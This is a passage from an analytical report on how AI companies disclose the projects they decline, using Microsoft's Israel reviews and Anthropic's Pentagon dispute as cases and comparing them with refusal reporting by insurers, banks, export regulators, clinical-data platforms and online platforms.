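The reports lack detail partly because many questions on the form asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and relied on documents they had already chosen to publish. The researchers recommended asking for more quantitative information, and for details of which parts of a submission had been independently audited, by whom, and what the auditors found. Their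 suggested follow-up questions cover who decides high-risk cases and how those cases reach senior staff, but not how many end in refusal.

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the scheme, has since revised the form with help from Microsoft and others. In Question 2.A of the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the OECD asks who has the authority to deploy an AI system, what evidence they require and which safeguards must be in place. A company can answer in full without revealing how many systems it approved or turned down.

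## What has come to light by other routes?

Outside assessments score companies on what they publish, not on whether it is accurate or complete. Journalists, employees, courts and investors have occasionally supplied evidence that readers can compare with a company's own account. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft's sale to a prison, Microsoft's services to the Israeli military, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

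### A sale among the refusals

In April 2019 Reuters reported that Microsoft had turned down two sales of face recognition software because of human rights concerns. Brad Smith, the company's president, had described them in a talk at Stanford University. One was the request from the California police. The other was for cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classed as not free. Smith also said Microsoft had agreed to supply face recognition to an American prison, because the setting was limited and the company thought the software would make the prison safer.

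Smith did not hide the sale, and nobody has shown that his list of refusals was wrong. But the headline mentioned only the refusals, and Microsoft's 2023 policy paper later used the California case as its example, not the prison. Microsoft had objected to scanning the public in two particular places but accepted scanning prisoners, who can hardly avoid the camera. Someone who knew only about the refusals might think that the company kept face recognition out of the justice system altogether. Readers also could not tell from the list of refusals how many sales Microsoft had approved.

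If Smith and the 2023 paper were describing the same police department, Microsoft's running total leaves out the California refusal, because the total starts in July 2019 and Reuters reported the refusal before then.

### Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel

On 15 May 2025, after months of press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft's staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. They found no evidence that the ministry had used Microsoft's AI or its cloud computing service, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

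*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported Microsoft's statement as an acknowledgement that the company had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

Microsoft also disclosed some decisions on individual requests. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, beyond what its contracts covered. It approved some requests and denied others, but did not say how many of each or describe the ones it denied.

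Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies.

### The August report and the second review

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli army's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. The reporters had leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

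The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. They equated the total to about 200 million hours of audio by converting the storage space, not by counting recordings.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known about any such surveillance and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. On 15 August it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants, and promised to publish the factual findings.

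Smith (2025) shared some of those findings with employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry, though he did not say how many.

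### What the later evidence contradicted

| Microsoft's position in May 2025 | What emerged later | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| It had found no evidence that the ministry broke its terms | The second review supported parts of the report on phone surveillance, and Microsoft disabled services | Overtaken by Microsoft's own findings |
| It had found no evidence that the ministry used its technology to harm people in Gaza | Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 used the stored calls to plan airstrikes | Disputed; Microsoft's published findings do not settle it |
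| It could not see the ministry's use of software on its own servers | Neither review covered this | Still unknown |
| It could not see the ministry's work on other companies' clouds | Neither review covered this | Still unknown |

The storage in the Netherlands was on Microsoft's own cloud, so it fell outside both of the gaps that Microsoft had named. The second review also relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. The first reviewers could have found at least some of the same evidence, and Microsoft has not explained why they didn't. They may have focused on whether the army used the technology to choose targets, asked the wrong employees, or received incomplete answers.

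Another limit became clear only in September, when Smith told employees that Microsoft does not open a customer's files in this kind of investigation. Readers in May could easily have assumed that the reviewers had looked at what the ministry kept in Azure. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft did not say that the ministry had broken its terms. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted, and Microsoft has not published any reply. After the August report appeared, the Israeli army said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is harder to accept, because Microsoft had confirmed in May that it sold the ministry cloud services.

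### What has happened since

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left the company. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, this followed an internal investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes also reported that several managers in the Israeli office's governance department had left and that headquarters had examined use by other military units. Its account relies largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. If the account is right, the figures in transparency reports could also be incomplete, because a head office can count only the projects that its local offices report.

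The National (2026) reported in early June that Microsoft had concluded its inquiry. Microsoft wrote in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It announced five follow-up steps, including stronger checks before it signs national security contracts and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) pointed out that the company did not mention the departures in Israel.

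Microsoft's sensitive-use counts may leave out cases that its contract checks cover. The sensitive-use programme examines AI projects, so a contract for plain data storage might not qualify, even if the customer used it to store intercepted calls. Microsoft gives no figures for its national security checks and does not say whether any of those cases also appear in its sensitive-use totals.

In July 2025, before the Guardian's report, 60 shareholders with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. A proposal at that year's annual meeting won over 26 per cent of the vote. Another 56 shareholders, with more than $300 million in shares, have filed a proposal for the meeting on 8 December 2026 that would have Microsoft report on how well its human rights checks work, including whether they detect misuse by military customers.

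Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in support of the proposal, argues that the June summary broke Microsoft's promise to share the factual findings. This criticism is largely fair, because Microsoft confirmed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services but did not publish dates, amounts or what the AI was used for. But the investors overstate the result when they write that the second review found mass surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft confirmed only parts of the reporting, and nobody on the review looked at the data.

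### What the Pentagon dispute revealed

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced a more detailed public record of what a company allows a government to do. Anthropic's half-yearly figures do not cover the uses it permits for government customers.

Anthropic says in an undated help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, that it may adapt its restrictions for particular government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. It gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. Anthropic does not name the customers on the page or say how many have such terms.

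The Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as of January 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

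In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might use emergency powers to make it provide its services without the restrictions, or would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

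Two days later, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave the company's reasons for refusing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could combine scattered data, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable. Better models might remove that objection, but they would make the surveillance he described easier.

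The statement also listed what the Pentagon already used Claude for, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. These permitted uses, and Anthropic's offer to drop most other restrictions, are as informative about how strict the company was as the two refusals that news reports concentrated on.

The exact wording of the refusals also matters. Anthropic refused mass surveillance of Americans but supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Microsoft told its employees that it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. If each company reported a project as "declined: mass surveillance", readers would not see that difference.

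#### Refusals that the company cannot police

The court record also shows that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The government version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It could therefore accurately report that it prohibited a use without knowing whether the Pentagon had complied.

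In a smaller case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A count of refused customers would not have included this case, because the agency was an accepted customer throughout.

Even the outcome of the main dispute is hard to classify. The Pentagon, an existing customer, asked for wider terms, and Anthropic granted most of them. Anthropic could record the case as an approval with conditions, one refusal, or two refusals.

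#### The price of going public

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The deal shows that a customer refused by one company can still find another supplier, though whether OpenAI accepted the uses that Anthropic had refused depends on the deal's terms. Microsoft similarly noted press reports that the Israeli ministry planned to move its data to a competitor.

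The courts have disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026), Judge Rita Lin cited complaints in Pentagon records about the company's "hostile manner through the press". In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk because its restrictions might interfere with military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's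 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The disagreement matters for transparency because, if Lin is right, Anthropic suffered for publicising its refusal, and other companies have a reason to refuse governments quietly. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic would have suffered for its restrictions even if it had stayed silent. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so either reading could discourage a competitor from refusing the same uses.

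### What each route can find

Journalists can interview people on the customer's side. The reporters on the Israeli story spoke to intelligence officers, whom Microsoft's reviewers apparently did not interview. But most of those sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check the parts that Microsoft did not confirm. News organisations also have good reason to prefer stories about wars, famous companies and very large numbers, so a careful refusal of a routine insurance project is unlikely to get prominent coverage. In the 2021 Reuters interviews, the executives themselves disclosed the ordinary commercial refusals.

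Employees can reveal projects that never became cases, but they may have reasons to stay silent or may know only part of the story. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, and that this made the work easier. Such employees might understand the project best but be the least inclined to report it. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says Microsoft fired four employees who had joined protests over Gaza in 2025, and argues that this may discourage others from raising concerns. Microsoft's new anonymous channel may help, but Microsoft receives the reports and decides what to do with them and what to publish.

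A contract dispute can bring out documents that neither side would normally publish, and each side can challenge the other's version. The court treated Anthropic's description of the Pentagon's terms as undisputed, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release. But this kind of evidence emerges only when the relationship breaks down. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If those suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would be no lawsuit to reveal what they had agreed to.

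Shareholders can ask awkward questions every year, long after reporters have moved on to other stories. But they have no right to read the case log, and their proposals are usually advisory even when they win a majority. The proposals also tend to follow existing scandals. The investors' 2026 statement draws on press reports and campaigners' work, so it does not independently confirm either.

These biases make it impossible to calculate how often companies misreport their decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 government contracts and describes 20 of them misleadingly. If reporters follow up ten tips and find six misleading descriptions, the rate among the contracts they examined is 60 per cent, but the true rate is 2 per cent. If another company had 200 misleading descriptions but no leaks, it would appear to have none.

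The Israeli case has the same problem on a smaller scale. The investors cite at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions with the Israeli military, but Microsoft has not published how many of these it examined or disabled, so nobody can calculate the rate of misuse.

A single case can still disprove a general assurance. The first Microsoft review involved dozens of interviews and an outside firm but missed evidence in the company's own records. When a company reports finding no evidence of misuse, readers therefore have reason to ask how it searched.

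## How do other industries report what they turn down?

Some businesses and governments already publish the refusal figures that are missing from AI companies' reports. The German insurer Allianz has published the share of sensitive deals it declined, and the British government counts the export licences it refuses. Banks that finance large projects mostly count the projects that went ahead. Online platforms such as Facebook publish more figures than any of these organisations. AI companies borrowed the platforms' format, but it suits account bans much better than reviews of customers' projects.

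### Insurers

A mine or a dam can rarely go ahead without insurance, so an insurer that refuses to cover it may stop it. Some insurers check sensitive deals for possible harm to the environment or to people's rights. Allianz (2025) reviewed 1,395 such transactions in 2022 and 800 in 2023, across its insurance and investment business.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reviewed | 1,395 | 800 |
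| Approved | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Approved with conditions | 15.6% | 26.0% |
| Declined | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Declined, calculated from the percentage | 33 or 34 | 39 |

Allianz's refusal rate doubled in a year, but it declined only five or six more deals. The rate rose mostly because the total number of reviewed deals shrank, as outright approvals fell by more than half, from about 1,140 to 553. Staff may have sent fewer routine deals to the reviewers in 2023. If so, the reviewers were no stricter than before, though anyone who saw only the two refusal rates would probably think they were.

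The 39 refusals also include deals that Allianz declined "as part of the overall risk evaluation". Allianz might therefore have counted a factory it turned down for having no sprinklers, even if nobody objected to what the factory made. In its progress report for 2024, Allianz (2025) did not repeat the breakdown and referred readers to its annual report.

Swiss Re, which mainly insures other insurers, also reports how many deals it screens before review. According to its *Sustainability Report* for 2025, staff screened 122,469 potential transactions that year and referred 767 of them, about 0.6 per cent, to specialists. The staff use an automated tool that uses the country, the industry and a watch list of companies and projects to rate each deal as low, medium or high risk, or to recommend abstaining. They must refer high-risk deals and may refer any others that worry them.

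The specialists recommend that Swiss Re proceed, proceed with conditions or abstain, and Swiss Re charts the number of each. Their recommendation is binding unless the staff appeal to the next level of management, which also weighs business considerations. Where the type of insurance allows it, someone must later check that the customer has met any conditions the specialists set.

Microsoft's figure of more than 450 submissions corresponds roughly to Swiss Re's 767 referrals. Microsoft's closest equivalent to Swiss Re's figure of 122,469 is its count of nearly 2,500 checks on generative AI products and features, but that count excludes other kinds of sensitive projects.

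Even Swiss Re's figures leave out some refusals. If an underwriter decides not to quote a price for a dubious deal, the deal is not referred and is not counted as an abstention. Swiss Re discloses this, so readers at least know that the number of abstentions is a minimum for the number of refusals.

Every six months Swiss Re checks whether staff followed the screening rules for deals that cover a single risk, and it records any breaches. The accounting firm KPMG has given the whole report limited assurance, the weaker of the two usual levels, according to Swiss Re's web page *Sustainability reporting and frameworks*. The page also has a spreadsheet with more detailed figures on referrals.

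The insurers are a useful precedent because they are private businesses that apply their own rules to customers who expect discretion, yet Allianz published its refusal rate. An AI company would find it harder to match Swiss Re's count of screened deals. Swiss Re can build the screening into software that its underwriters have to use because every insurance contract starts with a quote, whereas two engineers can start work on an AI feature without any paperwork.

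### Banks

Banks that sign the Equator Principles agree to assess the environmental and social risks of the large projects they finance, such as power stations and mines. They put each project in category A, B or C, for high, medium or low risk. Every year they report the deals that reached financial close, when the borrower can start drawing the money.

The British bank Lloyds closed 34 such deals in 2025, according to Equator Principles' *Lloyds Banking Group Plc (2025)*. One was in category A, 27 in B and 6 in C, and 25 of the 34 were power projects. A project that Lloyds refused would never have reached financial close, so these figures don't show how many the bank turned down. Microsoft's annual case studies have a similar bias.

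A few banks add a line about refusals. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo reports 14 completed projects for 2022 in *Projects assessed according to the Equator Principles* and adds, "No projects declined in 2022." Reporting zero refusals is more informative than leaving refusals out, but the figure's meaning depends on how many projects the bank considered and how many borrowers it discouraged before they applied.

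Banks that sign the Equator Principles have a sensible way of handling confidential cases. They must publish the names of most projects they finance, but can withhold a name under certain conditions. Equator Principles' *KfW IPEX-Bank GmbH (2025)* lists the German bank's projects by name, industry and country, and gives the number of undisclosed projects, which was six. An AI company could similarly describe some of its refusals and state how many it left out.

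Signatories must also review how well they apply the principles. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia closed 11 project finance deals in 2025, and its internal auditors examined a sample of them. They found "opportunities to strengthen" parts of the process, according to Equator Principles' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2025)*. The bank deserves credit for publishing this, but the auditors sampled only closed deals, so they could not have learned how the bank treated the projects it turned down.

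Outsiders can check a bank's list in ways that would not work for most AI projects. A power station has a known location, and its neighbours will notice if the builders ignore the conditions of the loan. But rejected borrowers seldom know that a bank used software to score them, let alone which company supplied it.

### Export licences

In the United Kingdom, companies need a licence to export weapons or civilian goods with military uses. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the government's business department, decides on applications and publishes the results every quarter. The most common type of licence, the standard licence, generally covers a set quantity of particular goods for a particular recipient.

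The Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports 10,921 decisions on standard licences in 2025. The unit issued 10,416 licences, refused 501 (4.6 per cent) and revoked 4.

Refusals averaged 304 a year from 2008 to 2024 but reached at least 500 in each of the last three years. The unit attributes the rise partly to a change in May 2022, when the government tightened its controls on goods for military use and extended them to China. The stricter rules increased the number of refusals because British exporters must still apply, and each refusal under the new rules adds to the count. Microsoft's ban on face recognition for US police, by contrast, probably reduced the company's number of refusals.

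#### What the count leaves out

*Strategic export controls*, the Export Control Joint Unit's guide to its methods, defines the unit's figures. The count of decisions excludes applications that the exporter withdrew, that the unit stopped, or that were for goods that turned out not to need a licence. If an exporter removes a doubtful item from an application and gets a licence for the rest, the unit does not count the removed item as a refusal. It counts a refusal only once if it confirms that refusal on appeal.

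The unit's figures on processing times do include withdrawn and stopped applications, so readers can estimate how many cases end without a decision. In the first quarter of 2026, staff closed 254 applications within 60 working days in the older of their two computer systems, or 78 per cent of all they closed there. In the newer system, they closed 3,151 within that time, or 92 per cent.

254 ÷ 0.78 + 3,151 ÷ 0.92 = about 3,750

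3,750 − 2,705 licensing decisions = about 1,050

More than a quarter of the applications therefore seem to have ended without a licensing decision. Many of them probably needed no licence. But if exporters dropped only a tenth of the 1,050 because they expected a refusal, counting those as refusals would raise the quarter's refusal rate from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. Withdrawals could distort an AI company's refusal rate just as much, and Microsoft publishes no data that could be used to estimate them.

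#### Reasons and corrections

The unit judges every application against eight published criteria and refuses a licence if it fails any of them. It also publishes how often it used the criteria as reasons for refusal. One refusal can rest on several criteria, so there are more reasons than refusals.

For each licence it issues or refuses in full, the unit also publishes a short description of the goods, chosen from a standard list. The descriptions show what the goods are without revealing their design. For example, a shotgun part might appear as "components for sporting shotguns". AI companies could write similar descriptions, such as "face recognition for police body cameras", without naming the customer.

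The unit's figures for 2025 contained mistakes, and the government's *Note of corrections* lists the old and new numbers. A processing error had left some countries out of the tables. The total value of licences in one table rose from £9.7 billion to £13.9 billion after the correction. The number of times the unit had used its refusal criteria fell from 1,186 to 939, because the unit had counted some uses more than once. Revocations rose from zero to four, and refusals stayed at 501.

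Readers can find some mistakes when a publisher provides both totals and the figures behind them. In its commentary for early 2026, the unit reported that it had closed 2,261 applications within 20 working days in the newer system, but the figures it listed for the three types of licence add up to 1,661. Someone apparently typed 1,174 instead of 1,774 for the largest type, which would explain the difference of 600. Microsoft's totals for 2023 and 2024 also disagree slightly, but it has published too little detail for readers to find the cause.

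Other weaknesses come from exporters, who estimate the value of their own goods and in some cases apply for far more than they expect to ship. The total value of licences issued fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, although the number of decisions fell by only 4 per cent. The count of decisions is much more reliable than the value because the unit makes the decisions itself.

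Export officials and AI reviewers ask similar questions about who will use a product, for what purpose, and whether it could help someone do harm. But unlike a sensitive-use review, an export licence has a legal definition and a public decision-maker. Shipping controlled goods without a licence is illegal, whereas a Microsoft employee who fails to report a sensitive project breaks a company rule, and the company decides whether to tell anyone outside. Export officials also have no sale to lose when they refuse a licence.

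### Clinical-trial data

Researchers who want to re-examine the results of a drug company's clinical trials can apply for the data through a shared platform. These requests resemble restricted-access applications more closely than insurance or export decisions do. Applicants explain who they are and what they plan to do, and the organisation that holds the data decides whether to share it.

Vivli, one of the largest platforms for sharing clinical trial data, had received 2,233 requests by 1 October 2026. It reports 1,054 approvals, 281 refusals, 865 withdrawals by researchers and 228 requests in progress.

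The refusal rate depends on which requests are counted. The 281 refusals are 12.6 per cent of all requests, but 21 per cent of those that ended in either an approval or a refusal. Withdrawals are three times as common as refusals. A researcher may withdraw because the grant ran out, the paperwork took too long, or someone at the drug company hinted that the request would be refused.

Vivli's four categories add up to 2,428, 195 more than the number of requests. Vivli does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that one request can go to several companies, which may give different answers. Vivli's list of refused requests, *Reasons for denial*, includes a proposal on heart disease three times because Pfizer, Regeneron and Bristol Myers Squibb each turned it down. If one company had agreed, Vivli might have counted the request as both approved and denied.

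Vivli's list of refused requests for clinical trial data is more detailed than anything AI companies publish about the applicants they refuse. It groups the refusals by reason and gives the company, the number of trials, the title of the research proposal and a reference number for each. The reasons include requests outside the company's sharing policy, data that the trial never collected, commercial aims, and legal or consent restrictions. Boehringer Ingelheim, for example, refused a project on the risk of identifying patients in anonymised trial data because the project fell outside its policy.

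This detail lets readers notice patterns. For example, about half of the entries under legal and consent restrictions concern Roche. The company may have stricter consent forms than others, or researchers may ask for data from its cancer trials more often. The list doesn't show which explanation is right, but a researcher or journalist could ask Roche.

Another scheme, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, also counted the questions researchers asked before applying. By August 2018, researchers had sent 161 inquiries about more than 200 trials run by Johnson & Johnson, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. The company could share data from 124 of those trials. The others were often unavailable because they were still running, had ended less than 18 months earlier, or were at too early a stage of testing for the scheme to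 cover.

Researchers who asked for a trial outside the scheme could still write a short case for an exception, but only one had done so. Almost everyone else gave up after the first answer, so there was no application to refuse. Microsoft's applicants may do the same when they find that their intended use is not on its list.

A drug company decides on each request, but Vivli also receives the request and keeps a record of it, so the company could not easily leave an awkward refusal out of the total. Applicants for restricted AI models send their forms straight to the developer, and nobody else has a copy of the full set.

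Drug companies differ from AI companies mainly in why they refuse requests. They mostly turn down requests for data because their policies or the patients' consent do not allow sharing, and seldom because the researcher seems dangerous. They can therefore publish the title of a refused project with little risk, but the title of a refused cybersecurity project might reveal which power grid the applicant wanted to test.

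### Online platforms

Google began publishing the number of government demands it received for users' data in 2010, and many internet and telephone companies followed. Platforms later added figures on the posts they removed and the accounts they closed. Anthropic's half-yearly figures on bans, appeals, child-safety reports and legal requests follow the same pattern. The format was designed for companies that make huge numbers of small decisions, mostly by software, not for a committee that spends weeks on one bank's lending project.

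Platforms also have to decide which requests to count. The Russian internet company Yandex turns down government requests that do not meet the legal requirements and, according to its *Transparency Report*, leaves them out of its statistics. This hides cases in which the company protected its users and raises its apparent compliance rate. If a company received 100 requests, rejected 30 as invalid and provided data in response to 65 of the other 70, it would appear to comply with 93 per cent of requests, although it had complied with only 65 per cent of those it received.

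#### The European Union's common format

For years each platform chose its own categories, which made comparisons difficult. The European Union's Digital Services Act standardized much of this reporting. Platforms must report orders from authorities, complaints about illegal content, action they took on their own initiative, appeals by users and how many decisions they reversed. They must also estimate how often their automated tools make mistakes. Most report once a year, but services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice, and the smallest companies are largely exempt.

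The European Commission adopted standard templates for these reports in November 2024. Companies began collecting data in the new format in July 2025 and published the first reports in it in early 2026. The templates fix the categories and the reporting periods, so a company can no longer switch from calendar years to financial years as Microsoft did. Anthropic's European report has the form it does because of these templates.

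#### A public record of each decision

The Act also created a public database of individual decisions. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find, cuts off a user's payments or suspends an account, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement specifies the restriction, whether it is based on a law or the platform's own terms, and whether software was involved. The platform must also send the Commission a version without personal data for the database, which opened in September 2023.

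An AI company could record each refusal the same way, with a date, a category of use and a reason. But the database lists only restrictions, not the posts that a platform examined and decided to keep, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate from it. A database of AI refusals would need to include approvals as well.

Researchers soon found errors in the database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms' restrictions, reasons and use of automation, and checked the records against the companies' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. Some of the problems arose because the database's categories did not always suit the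 platforms.

These were the first months of a new system, so the platforms may have improved since, but the method is still useful. The researchers could find the discrepancies because each company had described the same decisions twice, in the database and in its own report. A single published total, such as Microsoft's 1,900 submissions, can't be checked this way.

#### Audits and penalties

The largest services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its reporting duties, and give an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they recommend changes. The company then has a month to say how it will make those changes or explain why it won't. It must later publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information.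 The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

Before these audits began, Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021 on the posts and accounts that Facebook and Instagram had acted against. Meta announced in May 2022 that EY had found the figures fairly stated and the company's internal controls effective. This is good evidence that Meta calculated its published numbers properly, but EY did not judge whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or whether it should have published different numbers.

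An earlier German case shows that a company can report too little even when its count is accurate. A 2017 law required large platforms to publish how many complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported fewer than 2,000, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had counted complaints made through a special form that was hard to find, but not the many that users made with the ordinary reporting button. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report.

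A company that counted only the projects its staff had formally labelled "sensitive use" could undercount in the same way. The German authority could fine Facebook because the law defined what the company had to count, but an equally incomplete total from Microsoft might not break any rule.

### The five systems side by side

| System | What it counts | Outcomes published | Reasons | Who checks | If the figures are wrong |
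|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Deals reviewed: 800 at Allianz in 2023, 767 at Swiss Re in 2025 | Approved, approved with conditions, declined | Rules published, but no reason for each refusal | KPMG, for Swiss Re's report | Swiss Re records breaches of its screening rules and corrects the cause |
| Banks under the Equator Principles | Deals that reached financial close: 34 at Lloyds in 2025 | Financed; Intesa Sanpaolo also reports refusals | No, because most banks do not report refusals | Internal auditors, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia | The bank improves its process |
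| UK export licences | Decisions: 10,921 on standard licences in 2025 | Issued, refused, revoked | Eight criteria, with the number of times each was used | Government statisticians | The government publishes the old and new figures |
| Clinical-trial data | Requests: 2,233 at Vivli by October 2026 | Approved, denied, withdrawn, in progress | Yes, for each refused request | Readers can compare the total with the list of refusals | Vivli sets out no procedure alongside its figures |
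| Online platforms in the EU | Restrictions on posts and accounts: 353 million in the database's first 100 days | Removed, hidden, suspended, reversed on appeal | Yes, for each restriction | Independent auditors, for the largest services | The Commission can order changes or impose a fine |

### Do voluntary reports change what companies do?

In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2019), Christopher Parsons studied reports in which telecommunications companies disclosed how often government agencies had obtained their customers' data. He found that the reports were only partly effective. Some companies added more information in response to pressure, but governments did not necessarily become more open about their own demands.

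Parsons based his analysis on a theory of how disclosure changes a company's conduct. Readers must first be able to use the information in a decision, such as which telephone company to choose. The company must then notice the change in their behaviour and change its own in response. If either step fails, a company can publish a report every year without any effect on its conduct.

Reports on sensitive-use reviews often don't give buyers the information they need to compare suppliers. A hospital choosing a supplier might prefer a company with careful reviewers, but it cannot tell from Microsoft's total whether the reviewers are careful. The people most at risk usually have no say in the choice. For example, a driver whose face is scanned by a police camera did not pick the software and cannot switch to a competitor.

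Applicants for restricted access can respond more easily. A security firm that saw that one developer refused half of its applicants and another refused a tenth could apply to the second. Disclosure could therefore pressure the first developer to approve more applicants, including some it should refuse.

In the best-documented AI cases, companies changed their practices because of outside pressure rather than their own reports. Microsoft disabled services for the Israeli ministry after the Guardian's investigation, and Anthropic made its hidden restrictions visible after users complained. The reports may still have been useful, because critics can hold a company to a commitment it has published.

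Later evidence from Germany and the EU suggests that legal duties to report can solve some of the problems Parsons found in voluntary reports, especially the lack of common categories. But legal duties alone have not made the figures reliable. Facebook undercounted even though a law required it to report, and the platforms' first entries in the European database contradicted their own reports. Outsiders could point to both problems because a law specified what the companies had to count and there was a second set of figures to compare with the first.

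## Who can check the figures today?

As far as is publicly known, nobody outside an AI company regularly checks its published figures against its case log. Regulators could demand the log in some investigations, but they would first need reason to suspect that the company had broken a law. The newer AI laws mostly cover the models, and the assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI let into their offices in late 2026 also mostly examine the models. A company could therefore comply with these laws and satisfy the assessors while publishing the wrong number of declined projects.

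### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for high-risk uses of AI, such as scoring borrowers.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, which includes the model's acceptable use policy. For the most capable models, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Article 91 lets the European Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer has complied. Article 92 also lets the Commission test a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

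Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 91 is broad enough to cover part of a case log, but only if the log bears on one of the developer's duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, lists limiting access to vetted users as one safeguard for dangerous models. So if OpenAI relied on vetting to keep poisoners from using a biology model, the Commission could ask how many applicants it had rejected and why. The Commission would have much less reason to ask how many police forces OpenAI had turned down, because the code's safety chapter concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

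The Act's rules on high-risk uses are closer to sensitive-use reviews. A company that sells a lending system will have to document the system's risks, and national authorities will be able to inspect the documents. If the company decides that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk, Article 6 requires it to record its reasoning. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

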